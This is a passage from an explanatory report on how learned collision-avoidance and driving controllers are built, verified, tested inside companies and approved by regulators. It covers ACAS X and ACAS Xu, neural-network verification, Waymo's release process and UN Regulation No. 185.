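Large airliners carry a system that warns the pilots when another aircraft comes too close and tells them to climb or descend. The current system, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), follows hand-written rules. It extends both flight paths in a straight line to estimate how close the aircraft will come, and assumes pilots respond after five seconds. Engineers added to these rules over many years, and according to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), the justification for some of them has been lost.

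TCAS's rules can fail when pilots don't behave as expected. In 2002, TCAS gave opposite instructions to two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany. One crew followed an air traffic controller instead, and the aircraft collided. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its advice to the other crew, but its rules did not allow this.

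In 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a successor, ACAS X. Its developers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory describe how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and how bad each outcome would be. A computer then works out the advice, so the developers do not write rules for each situation.

### Encounters drawn from radar records

Near-collisions are so rare that recordings contain too few for a test. Lincoln Laboratory therefore used nine months of American radar data to build an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they come close to each other. A program draws new pairs of flight paths from the model, and the simulator adds sensor errors and pilot delays.

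Encounter models have improved considerably since the 1980s. The datasets that Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) list range from 1,683 encounters at 12 radar sites to 427,367 at 134 sites. Some early models represented only vertical motion, while later ones let both aircraft turn and change speed several times.

### How the computer fills the table

To compute the advice, engineers first divide the possible situations into states, each a combination of the two aircraft's positions and speeds. A realistic model may need 10 million states. The engineers set a very large penalty for a near-collision and small penalties for alerting the pilots or reversing an advisory. They then use dynamic programming to find the advisory with the lowest expected penalty in each state, working backwards from when the aircraft would meet.

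Here is a small example with made-up numbers. A near-collision costs 10,000, each second of alert costs 10, and the aircraft nearly collide if they are in the same altitude band when they meet. Without an alert, our aircraft has an 80% chance of staying in its band for the next second and a 20% chance of drifting to a neighbouring one. With a "climb" alert, it has a 90% chance of moving up a band and a 10% chance of staying. If both aircraft are in the same band one second before they meet, the expected costs are

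```
No alert    0.8 × 10,000        = 8,000
Climb       10 + 0.1 × 10,000   = 1,010
```

The program stores "climb" and the cost of 1,010 for this state. By the same method, a state in which the aircraft are one band apart costs 10. The program uses these results to compare the options two seconds before the meeting:

```
No alert    0.8 × 1,010 + 0.2 × 10        = 810
Climb       10 + 0.1 × 1,010 + 0.9 × 10   = 120
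```

Alerting at once is therefore better than waiting. The program continues backwards until every state has an advisory. In 2012 this took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 MB. In flight, the system looks up advisories in the table once per second. Because its sensors are imprecise, it weights several possible states by their probability.

The computer optimises the resulting table, calculating each entry from stated probabilities and penalties, and an engineer can look up any entry. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a computing centre in Massachusetts, calls this process machine learning, but no training program adjusts weights to match examples.

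An entry in the table is the best choice only if the probabilities and penalties used to compute it are right. Lincoln Laboratory's engineers did not include approaches to parallel runways in the model they used for optimisation. In tests on such approaches, ACAS X issued 10,363 advisories, compared with 7,580 from TCAS. The developers later made a separate table for these approaches.

### Changing the costs and measuring the risk

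Engineers review the simulated results and change the penalties when they dislike how the system behaves. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of this over fifteen months. The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The engineers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. The final version reversed its advice about two-thirds less often than TCAS.

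Researchers who train driving controllers also adjust rewards by trial and error. The aviation team had the advantage of checking each version against more than 100,000 recorded encounters and millions of simulated ones. But it used the same recordings and American encounter model throughout, so nine rounds of changes may have fitted the rewards to quirks in those data. A separate European model was also used to check safety.

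The main measure of safety is the risk ratio:

```
risk ratio = probability of a near-collision with the system
             / probability of a near-collision without it
```

A near-collision means that the aircraft pass within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. Holland and colleagues found a risk ratio of 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X. For a set of encounters that would produce 10,000 near-collisions without any system, this means:

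| | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions with the system | 360 | 148 |
| Of these, caused by the system's own advice | 162 | 81 |

ACAS X prevents nearly all near-collisions, but more than half of those that remain would not have happened without it. The risk ratio can be low despite such cases, so the engineers examine them separately.

The ratio also depends on the simulation. A year earlier, Kochenderfer and colleagues had reported ratios of 9.0% for TCAS and 4.8% for ACAS X. TCAS was already in service, so its lower ratio in the later paper probably came from different encounters or assumptions, not from changes to the system. The comparison between the two systems is more stable. The risk with ACAS X was 47% lower than with TCAS in the first paper and 59% lower in the second.

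### Neural networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, has five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. Its table is more than 2 GB, which *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes as too large for older aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. These networks do learn from examples, because the table supplies the correct score for each advisory in each listed situation.

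The prototype has 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network takes as input the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds. By my count, each has 13,305 parameters, so all 45 need about 2.4 MB.

The networks also produce scores for situations between the table's entries, where no example gives the correct score. Testers had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) considered this insufficient to rule out faulty advice. Their paper, *Reluplex*, presents a program that can prove that a rule holds for every input in a stated region, or find an input that breaks it.

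The proof works by dividing the inputs into cases. Each node in these networks outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Take a tiny network that computes max(0, x) – max(0, –x). If x is positive or zero, the result is x – 0 = x. If x is negative, the result is 0 – (–x) = x. Checking these two cases proves that the output equals the input for infinitely many values of x. A network with 300 nodes can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, far too many to check one by one, so Reluplex splits a node into its two cases only when necessary.

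Katz and colleagues tested ten rules, including these:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, in two sets of conditions | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| Advise a strong right turn if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | Proved for the one network tested |
| Give "clear of conflict" a good enough score if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
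| Never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst choice in similar conditions | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 |
| Never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large | No answer for the one network tested |
| After "weak left", advise only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation is large | Refuted for the one network tested |

The 35 refutations turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly tended to repeat their previous advisory. The rule had been too strict. The last refutation was a real discrepancy with the table that the researchers planned to correct by retraining.

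### Following the advice to the end of an encounter

Proving that a network's advice prevents collisions requires closed-loop analysis, which also covers how the aircraft move and what the networks advise next. A proof that a network always advises a turn does not show that the turn prevents a collision. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) used closed-loop analysis to verify two open-source systems, but both were simplified examples inspired by early versions of ACAS X.

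Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 networks themselves. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately and another that flies straight at constant speed. Starting from near-collisions, they worked backwards second by second to find which earlier situations could lead to one under the networks' advice. They rounded the positions, speeds and angles to keep the number of situations finite, and replayed any failure with the original values.

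They usually found a collision within a minute. In one case, the aircraft was too slow to escape a fast intruder, even though it began to turn as soon as the system became active. In another, it was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into danger. In a third, it switched suddenly from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. The switch came when the angle to the other aircraft jumped from –180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to a network.

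Bak and Tran also measured how easily random simulation would find such failures. They ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million encounters, drawn evenly from the whole operating range. Batches averaged 17 collisions when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when their altitudes were converging, so about 93% of converging batches would contain none. By the zero-failure formula, a batch with no collisions supports an upper limit of two failures per million encounters. That limit would be correct, because the actual rate was about one in 21 million, but the tester would see no sign of the fault.

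Because the encounters were drawn evenly, these rates do not apply to real traffic. The networks were an early prototype, so their failures are not evidence against the ACAS Xu table. The failures show that good average performance can hide repeatable faults, which an engineer could fix once someone found them.

Bak and Tran proved that the version with rounded inputs is safe when the aircraft fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,320 km/h), faster than most unmanned aircraft can fly. The proof covers every state in that range, however rare, but does not apply to the original system. They found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

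A proof therefore makes sampling unnecessary within its stated region, but its assumptions must still be justified. The sensor and aircraft models must match reality, and the rule must express what safety requires. Real sensors and pilots usually make the task harder, so a collision found under ideal conditions is strong evidence of a fault, while a proof of safety under those conditions is weaker evidence because it may not hold with noise or a late response. The method suits these networks because they receive only a few numbers. For a driving model that works from camera images, even defining the region of images that contain a pedestrian would be difficult.

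### Why encounter frequencies are easier to defend

A collision avoidance test usually involves two aircraft, with no pedestrians, parked cars or temporary road markings. Radar also records nearly all the transponder-equipped traffic in its area, whereas a car's sensors record only its own surroundings. An estimate of how often an encounter occurs is therefore easier to defend than one for most urban road scenarios. Testers need this estimate when they simulate dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and weight the results to correct for it.

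The other inputs to the simulation may be less reliable. Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, finds that validation studies have relied heavily on large sets of encounters but given limited attention to sensor errors and differences between pilots. If the simulated pilots always respond on time, the results can be misleading even when the count of encounters is accurate.

New aircraft also change the traffic. A model built from radar records of airliners and private planes cannot predict how often those aircraft will meet delivery drones or air taxis. Unmanned aircraft must also avoid aircraft without transponders. *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2009) describes separate models that MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed for unconventional aircraft. A more recent roadmap from the laboratory extends the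 modelling to airspace around the busiest airports. Developers still have to assume some encounter frequencies until enough of the new aircraft are flying to measure them.

### Who accepts the evidence

Standards committees first decide what a collision avoidance system must achieve. They work within RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, which bring together industry and government. The aviation authority then uses the committees' standards to help it certify equipment. One RTCA committee, SC-147, developed ACAS Xu. Every manufacturer can use the same table of advice, so the experts can examine it in detail, whereas each carmaker has its own controller.

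As in the car industry, existing software standards do not suit neural networks well, so authorities and standards bodies are preparing new rules. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

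EASA is also extending its technical guidance. In June 2026 it released a draft that covers reinforcement learning and operations in which a person may be absent altogether, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft is a further step towards rules, but manufacturers cannot yet obtain approval under it.

SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE are writing a more specific standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presents the seventh draft, with publication planned for June 2026. The first edition covers only systems that learn from labelled examples before use and do not change afterwards. It excludes functions that need the two highest levels of development assurance, A and B, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

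The first edition would cover the method used to train the ACAS Xu networks, but it would exclude the networks themselves if a safety assessment assigned them level A or B. Only a later edition could cover a controller trained by reinforcement learning, as many of the driving controllers described earlier were. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a study of what the standard would need to cover reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027.

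Under the European framework, EASA (2026) also wants developers to explain how they selected and labelled their data and whether the data represent the conditions in which the system will operate. It has funded research on how to assess whether data are complete. The draft ARP6983/ED-324 sets data-quality requirements at the level of the whole system. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), by NASA researchers who advise the FAA, similarly recommends that data be at least representative, relevant, complete and accurate, but does not specify how much evidence is enough.

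A program can easily confirm that the training data for the ACAS Xu networks include every entry in the table. This check does not show whether the table suits the traffic that the aircraft will meet, which depends on the encounter model.

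## Who trains, tests and releases a controller inside the company

A company's release board rarely watches individual test runs. It reads pass rates, coverage figures and lists of open problems, all of which depend on thousands of small decisions by training technicians. A wrong decision can go unnoticed in training and testing, so someone other than the technician who made it needs to check it.

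### Four jobs and the checks on them

A labeller decides what a scenario is called. Borderline cases, such as a car that crosses the lane marking and then goes back, cause the most trouble. To catch mistakes, a second person can label the same scenarios without seeing the first person's labels. If each person gets a yes-or-no label wrong 2% of the time, independently, they will disagree on about 390 of 10,000 scenarios and make the same mistake on about four. A third person then settles the disagreements. This check fails if both labellers rely on the same faulty weather record, so someone also has to compare a sample of the labels with the camera images before the company deletes the images.

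A scenario engineer decides what to vary and what to keep fixed. If the engineer leaves the road dry in all 600 versions of a cut-in, nobody can tell from the pass rate that wet roads were not tested. A colleague can find the gap by going through the operating domain line by line and asking why wherever a value never changes.

A training engineer decides what to reward. The engineer can check the reward in less than a day, without a training run, by calculating the total for a few drives that everyone would rank the same way, such as Knox and colleagues' parked car and the car that crashes halfway. After training, someone else should write the rules for marking the tests. If Sisask and colleagues had marked their controller with the rule they used in training, its detour around the red-light line would have counted as a pass.

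A test analyst decides whether each failure is real or caused by the simulator. Simulator faults are common, as Lu and colleagues found with replayed traffic, so analysts often have good reason to discard a run. But they tend to investigate only the crashes and not the passes. Suppose 10,000 runs produce 40 crashes, of which 15 are false, and another 15 runs pass that would have crashed in reality. After the analyst removes the false crashes, the report shows 25 crashes when the true number is 40. A second analyst should therefore examine some of the passes, especially the near misses, and repeat doubtful runs on a track.

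A system tester told Song and colleagues that some critical failures occur only occasionally and are hard to reproduce, even under identical conditions. None of the practitioners they interviewed knew a generally effective remedy. It is safer to keep such a failure on the list of open problems, because it may be real even if nobody can reproduce it.

### What the rules ask of these people

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, describes what the safety case for an autonomous product has to address and calls for an independent assessment. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and treats a dataset as having its own life cycle, from the first requirements to checking and maintenance. Both are about products and how companies develop them, and neither is a personal licence for a labeller or test analyst.

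The United Nations rules adopted in June 2026 require each manufacturer to have a safety management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks it uses to control safety. According to UN News (2026), auditors must examine this system, which must cover the full life cycle of the automated driving system. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes periodic independent audits, both internal and external, in the draft of the global version.

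Countries and industry are still negotiating the guidance on how to interpret these duties. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a proposal under which manufacturers would manage the qualifications and experience of people whose decisions affect safety. A related proposal would remove the sentence saying that companies are expected to develop competence actively through structured training. The new text refers only to having and maintaining training plans. An auditor can easily check that a plan exists, but a company with a good plan can still have poorly trained analysts.

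GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a proposal that would let manufacturers document the responsibilities, training, supervision and experience of staff who work with simulations, instead of requiring specific qualifications and role profiles. In the same document, the European Commission's proposal on test laboratories mentions ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for competence and impartiality, but does not require accreditation. This flexibility has some merit, because the jobs are new and a fixed list of diplomas would soon be out of date, but it also leaves the auditor to decide what counts as competent.

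China has gone further towards a recognised qualification. It added "AI trainer", which includes data labelling as a specialism, to its official occupations in 2020, and a tester of intelligent connected vehicles in 2024. The AI trainer occupation covers many industries, so a certificate in it does not show that the holder can recognise a dangerous cut-in. Neither title makes its holder independent of the development team.

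A company can also measure competence directly by planting errors. Suppose an assessor secretly adds 50 wrong labels to a batch, and the person who checks it finds 40 of them along with 120 genuine mistakes. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as the genuine ones, the checker finds about 80% of both. The batch then had about 150 genuine mistakes, and about 30 are still there. The same method works for test analysts if the assessor plants failures with known causes.

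### Who may see, change and waive

Even competent people can undermine a test if they hold too many powers at once. In accounting, the person who orders goods should not also approve the payment. A similar separation for learned controllers might look like this:

| Power | Who should hold it | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| To see held-out scenarios | A test team that does not train the controller | Training on the test |
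| To change a pass criterion | The criterion's owner, with the release board's approval, before the test | Fitting the criterion to the result |
| To waive a failure | The release board, in writing, after hearing the safety assessor | Quietly dropping an inconvenient result |

The first rule causes a practical problem, because developers can't fix a failure they know nothing about. The test team can tell them, for instance, that the controller brakes too late in cut-ins on wet roads, without handing over the scenario file. If the developers need the file, the test team has to replace that scenario.

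The second rule matters most when the result is close. Suppose the criterion requires a headway of at least 0.5 seconds after a cut-in, and the controller keeps 0.48. An engineer may argue that 0.45 would be safe enough, and may be right. But the team would probably not have reconsidered the threshold if the controller had kept 0.52. The board should therefore see the result measured against the original criterion and treat any exception as a waiver.

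A very small company cannot divide the work this way. One of the nine companies that Song and colleagues studied has two to ten employees. A company that small could ask an outside test body to keep the held-out scenarios. In *Testing and certification of automated vehicles*, a report for the European Commission, Baldini (2020) recommended a common European scenario database and common processes with clearly defined roles. Such a database could help small developers if some of its scenarios remained secret.

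### How Waymo decides on a release

Waymo has published an unusually detailed account of how it approves new software. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, who all work for the company, list twelve criteria:

| Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazard analyses, and proof that the resulting safety requirements have been met |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
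| Verification and validation | A passed check for each requirement, or a risk assessment if there is none |
| Collision avoidance | Results in conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded cars |
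| Traffic rules | Scores in groups of scenarios, and rates of violations on the road or in simulation |
| Vulnerable road users | Analysis of notable events with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity situations | Coverage of foreseeable situations with high injury potential, and the controller's performance in them |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible outcome of each bug found on the road or in simulation |
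| Risk management | Risks still above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars already in service |

Scenario tests provide only part of this evidence. Waymo also considers how often new kinds of high-severity situations turn up, which serves a similar purpose to the missing-mass estimate.

In its collision avoidance tests, Waymo scores scenarios in groups. A scenario counts for the system if the system does better than the reference driver, and against it if the system does worse. Suppose a group has 100 scenarios of equal weight, and the system does better in 12 and worse in 5. Its net score is +7, so it could pass despite the five worse results. Waymo may still catch those five cases with its other criteria, particularly if they involve pedestrians or severe injuries.

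Each assessment method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports on the candidate software. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation for the Safety Board, which makes the decision. The targets go through the same steps, and Waymo sets or reconfirms them before each evaluation. This closely matches the second rule in the table of powers. For waivers, the process requires someone to review and approve each risk that remains above "very low" after countermeasures. Favarò and colleagues do not say who may see the test scenarios.

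A separate team led by certified safety experts prepares the safety case. These experts did not develop or carry out the assessment methods. The owners of the methods correct factual errors, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. All these people work for Waymo, but the team writing the safety case is not defending its own test methods.

The board can also approve software with restrictions. It might exclude dense fog, introduce the software to a few cars first, limit the total mileage or allow fewer miles in a city with less predictable weather. A mileage limit keeps the possible harm small, but so few miles can't confirm the predicted crash rate. Suppose the evidence only rules out rates above one serious crash every 2 million miles. If the board limits the first phase to 200,000 miles, it should expect no more than 0.1 serious crashes. But by the zero-failure formula, a first phase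 without a serious crash would only rule out rates above about one every 67,000 miles.

None of the twelve criteria formally takes priority over the others, although a single event has blocked a release in the past. Favarò and colleagues say that all the risks cannot currently be added together numerically, so the final step is a qualitative judgement. They publish no numerical targets. An outsider can see who decided and what kind of evidence they used, but cannot check whether the evidence was good enough.

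The process also has to predict what happens on the road. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) called for monitoring after release to see whether the cars met the standards used to approve them. The list of criteria includes traffic rules, but in October 2025, five months after it appeared, NHTSA opened its investigation into how Waymo cars behave around school buses. The published description of the process does not show whether the board had known of the risk and judged it small.

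Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, has published the structure of its safety case. It divides the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe into five parts that Aurora has to prove: the vehicle must be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Waymo's paper explains more about who judges the evidence. Favarò and colleagues found that earlier publications, including those from other developers, had not settled how to turn a safety case into a release decision.

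### How nine practitioners decide when to stop testing

Song and colleagues found the same difficulty at other companies when they interviewed nine practitioners. The group included testers, engineers and managers with 2 to 14 years in industry. Each interview lasted 45 to 75 minutes and used nine prepared questions, with follow-ups. Participants could correct their transcripts. The researchers sorted passages from the transcripts into themes they had not chosen beforehand.

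Several practitioners described ways to extend a set of scenarios. One recommended using AI-assisted generation with large amounts of recorded traffic to find unexpected combinations. Another described a collection, sorted by driving conditions, that grows continuously with road data and generated scenarios. Deciding when to stop testing was harder, and no practitioner reported an established rule for it. One evaluated results against requirements set before the tests began, much as Waymo does. Two relied partly on engineering experience when it was unclear whether they had tested enough.

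The interviews are good evidence that experienced people find this hard, but not of how common each practice is. Calls for volunteers on LinkedIn and X produced no participants. The researchers did not observe testing or inspect test records, and interviewees may describe their company's process as more orderly than it is. But that bias would make them less likely to admit that they lack a stopping rule, so the admission is fairly credible.

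### Pressure on the people who sign

Two of the nine practitioners said that time and resources affect how much testing takes place. Limited equipment and tight schedules can reduce coverage or make a team accept known limitations. A company may therefore stop testing for reasons unrelated to safety, though these accounts don't show that managers overrule safety staff.

A delay has immediate, visible consequences, while a fault that the tests missed may never cause a crash. A board under pressure can therefore approve several weak releases and appear to have been right each time. But any company with cars on the road also has reason to be cautious, because a crash can lead regulators to suspend its permits. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the 2023 crash in San Francisco.

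An independent assessor has less to lose from a delay and has not spent months defending the design. Favarò and colleagues similarly say that their separate safety-case team reduces confirmation bias and helps find weaknesses in the argument. An internal assessor also knows the system well and can question its engineers every day. But the assessor's salary and promotion depend on the company, so the assessor should at least report to someone not responsible for the launch date.

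An external assessor is under less of that pressure but knows less about the software. The company usually pays the assessor and controls access to the records. Engineers may also become less careful if they expect someone else to find their mistakes.

The standard the assessor applies also matters. CleanTechnica's *Safety Audit of Waymo Comes to Some Surprising Findings Not* (2025) reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme, in which people advise a car that needs help. The auditors spent several days on site and confirmed that the programme followed the best practice of the AVSC, an industry consortium. The audit is useful evidence about remote assistance, but it measured the programme against the industry's own rules and did not assess a decision to release driving software.

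External assessors can do some valuable checks without understanding the whole controller. Suppose a company has dismissed 500 failures as simulator faults, and 5% of them were real. An assessor who reviews 60 at random has at least a 95% chance of including a real failure, but also needs enough skill to recognise it. The assessor has to choose the 60 because the company could leave out the doubtful ones.

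## Who approves a controller from outside the company

In Europe, Japan and China, a public authority must approve a driverless car before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal authority can act afterwards. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a separate text for each system. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada.

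The two texts have the same technical requirements but different legal effects. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law-firm blog, explains that a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and that those countries recognise each other's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation is only a template, and each country decides whether to turn it into national law. According to the session reports in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), twelve parties, including the United States, China and the European Union, voted for the Global Technical Regulation, and three abstained.

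### What the manufacturer submits

Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It applies to systems that perform the whole driving task, even if they sometimes hand control back to a person. The manufacturer has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley notes that the draft of the global text did not set a single performance figure for this. The evidence comes in several parts, shown here with made-up examples for a motorway system:

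| What the manufacturer submits | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of the system and its operating domain | Motorways in daylight, without snow, at up to 130 km/h |
| Safety management system | Who may change a pass criterion, and who checks the change |
| Evidence that the test tools are credible | Simulated and measured braking distances on a damp track |
| Safety case | The claim that the system avoids preventable cut-in collisions, with the supporting tests |
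| Plan for monitoring after release | How the company will notice if its cars start to follow others too closely |

The manufacturer must also describe how it identifies, generates and selects scenarios from recorded data, expert knowledge and random generation. The scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations that need prompt action, and failures of the system itself. Some must also require the system to start a fallback response, such as a minimal risk manoeuvre. Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, quotes the relevant paragraphs in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. For the Dutch cut-in, a normal scenario might leave a gap of 40 metres and a critical one might leave 11. In a failure scenario, the radar might stop working as the other car moves over.

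To derive such scenarios, a manufacturer can go through its operating domain, list what other road users might do there, and then choose values up to the limits of the domain. An annex to the regulation helps with the list by giving typical behaviour of pedestrians, cyclists and animals. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user", which could add scenarios to every manufacturer's list. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the working party postponed the question.

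In the safety case, the manufacturer must explain how the chosen scenarios give "reasonable coverage of the ODD [operating domain] and its boundaries". The manufacturer states its own method, metrics and targets. The same tests can score very differently on two metrics, so an assessor has to judge whether the chosen metric suits the system before relying on the coverage percentage.

The paragraphs Foretellix quotes require the combined coverage of simulation, track tests and road tests to support the safety case, so they don't justify its conclusion that miles driven no longer count as evidence. Foretellix also has a commercial interest in manufacturers buying coverage tools.

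### What the authority checks and tests

The authority, or a test body working for it, audits the safety management system and assesses the safety case. It checks whether the tests are relevant and consistent and whether they cover enough of the operating domain. A gap in one kind of testing is acceptable if another kind fills it. For example, if nobody has validated the simulator's tyre model for damp roads, the manufacturer can test the controller on a damp track. Insufficient coverage can be a reason to reject the safety case.

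The authority can also run confirmatory tests to see whether the manufacturer's claims hold. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed an explanation of the paragraph on choosing them. According to the European Commission's *ADS* (2026), the assessor may start from the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case. The tests may be virtual and may take place inside the operating domain, at its edge or outside it. For the motorway system, they might look like this:

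| Place in the operating domain | Test | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | A car cuts in 20 metres ahead in daylight | No collision |
| At the edge | The same cut-in as daylight fades | No collision, and the system prepares to hand over or stop |
| Outside | Snow starts to fall during the trip | The system notices and ends automated driving safely |

The last test checks whether the system recognises that snow has taken it outside its operating domain, not whether the car drives well in snow. The manufacturer may have tested this recognition mainly with its own examples.

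An assessor can learn little about the failure rate from a few confirmatory tests. Thirty passes without a failure rule out only rates above about 10% by the zero-failure formula, even if the assessor draws the tests at random. The tests are more useful for checking the manufacturer's other results. If the simulator predicted that the car would stop with 3.5 metres to spare and it stops with only one metre on the track, the assessor has reason to question thousands of simulated passes.

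SAE International, the engineering association, wanted the text to state the authority's powers more explicitly. SAE's *ADS* (2026) proposed that an authority may name situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request further tests under an agreed protocol. The authority could also vary the starting conditions, the parameter ranges or the environment. For example, an assessor could change a cut-in from 20 metres to 17 and see whether the result still holds.

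Under both proposals, virtual tests should stay within what the manufacturer's simulator can do, which is reasonable because a result from outside the simulator's validated range is weak evidence. But tests in a simulator that cannot represent floodwater cannot show that the controller drives into it. The authority then has to move the test to a track or ask for better tools.

The adopted text also has gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in September 2026 Britain listed requirements with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. A manufacturer may therefore have a duty that assessors have no clear instruction in the regulation to check. The working group planned to discuss the text's consistency in The Hague in December.

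### Who grants the approval

Under Regulation No. 185, the type-approval authority of one country grants the approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked whether the paragraph on the competence of authorities also applied to countries that only receive an approval, and Britain's representative said it applied only to those that grant one. So a country can accept an approved car without employing anyone who can assess a safety case.

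This saves manufacturers from repeating the assessment in every country. But one weak review can affect many countries, and a manufacturer that can choose where to apply has some reason to prefer a lenient authority. The competence requirement should limit this problem, but only if somebody checks that the granting authorities meet it.

Each state decides under its own law whether an approved driverless vehicle may use public roads. *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (electrive, 2026) points out that the regulation does not automatically allow this.

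Britain and its approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, have also raised the possibility of approving an automated driving system separately from the car. A supplier could then sell one approved system to several carmakers without a full assessment each time. But the same controller may brake differently in a heavier car, and the supplier may not want to share its test records with the carmaker. Legal responsibility could also become unclear, according to the British paper.

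### Reports from cars in service

After approval, manufacturers have to monitor their cars and report significant safety events to the authority. Each car must also carry a data recorder for automated driving. A company might record every instance of hard braking for its own analysis but report only those above a threshold. The draft guidance for the UN rules contains reporting templates with such thresholds, so the final version will affect how much an authority sees.

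An authority that counts near-crashes as well as crashes could notice a deterioration in safety sooner. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on early warning signs, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, almost four times as many, from SHRP2, the American study of everyday driving. Given a random crash and a random normal drive, a ranking based on the distance to the vehicle ahead would rate the crash as more dangerous 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

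Time to collision scored 0.832. Both results come from human drivers, and an automated car may crash with a normal gap ahead of it. Neither measure would have captured the officer who disappeared from view at the junction in May 2026, for example. Reports of unusual behaviour are therefore needed alongside counts of short gaps.

### When the rules take effect

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in roughly a month. The official United Nations notice gives a later date for Regulation No. 185, which will count as adopted and enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless too many countries object. A country may accept the regulation but announce that it will not apply it from that date. The global text entered the UN's registry in June, but it has no effect on manufacturers until a country writes it into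 national law.

The guidance document will probably arrive later. It presents the regulation's text in a table with explanations and examples, and adds no new obligations. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) records that some countries wanted to finish it early, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations. In September the working party sent a revised version to the forum for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027. Authorities could therefore receive their first applications about two months before there is agreed guidance on assessing them.

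Countries have also begun to discuss how the rules should treat learned controllers. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining end-to-end systems, in which one model performs the whole driving task. It said that assessors can see little of how the model reaches a decision and may be unable to reproduce a failure, and that investigators may not find the cause of a failure. Japan wants to settle these issues before deciding whether such systems need their own requirements.

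The Netherlands suggested an AI management system, which would govern how a company handles data, training, testing and changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one aim is to avoid repeating the approval for every model update, which would suit companies that retrain often. But a well-run process can still produce a controller that is worse at something than the previous version, so the authority would need test results for the new version as well as evidence that the company followed its process.

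### Approval in the European Union

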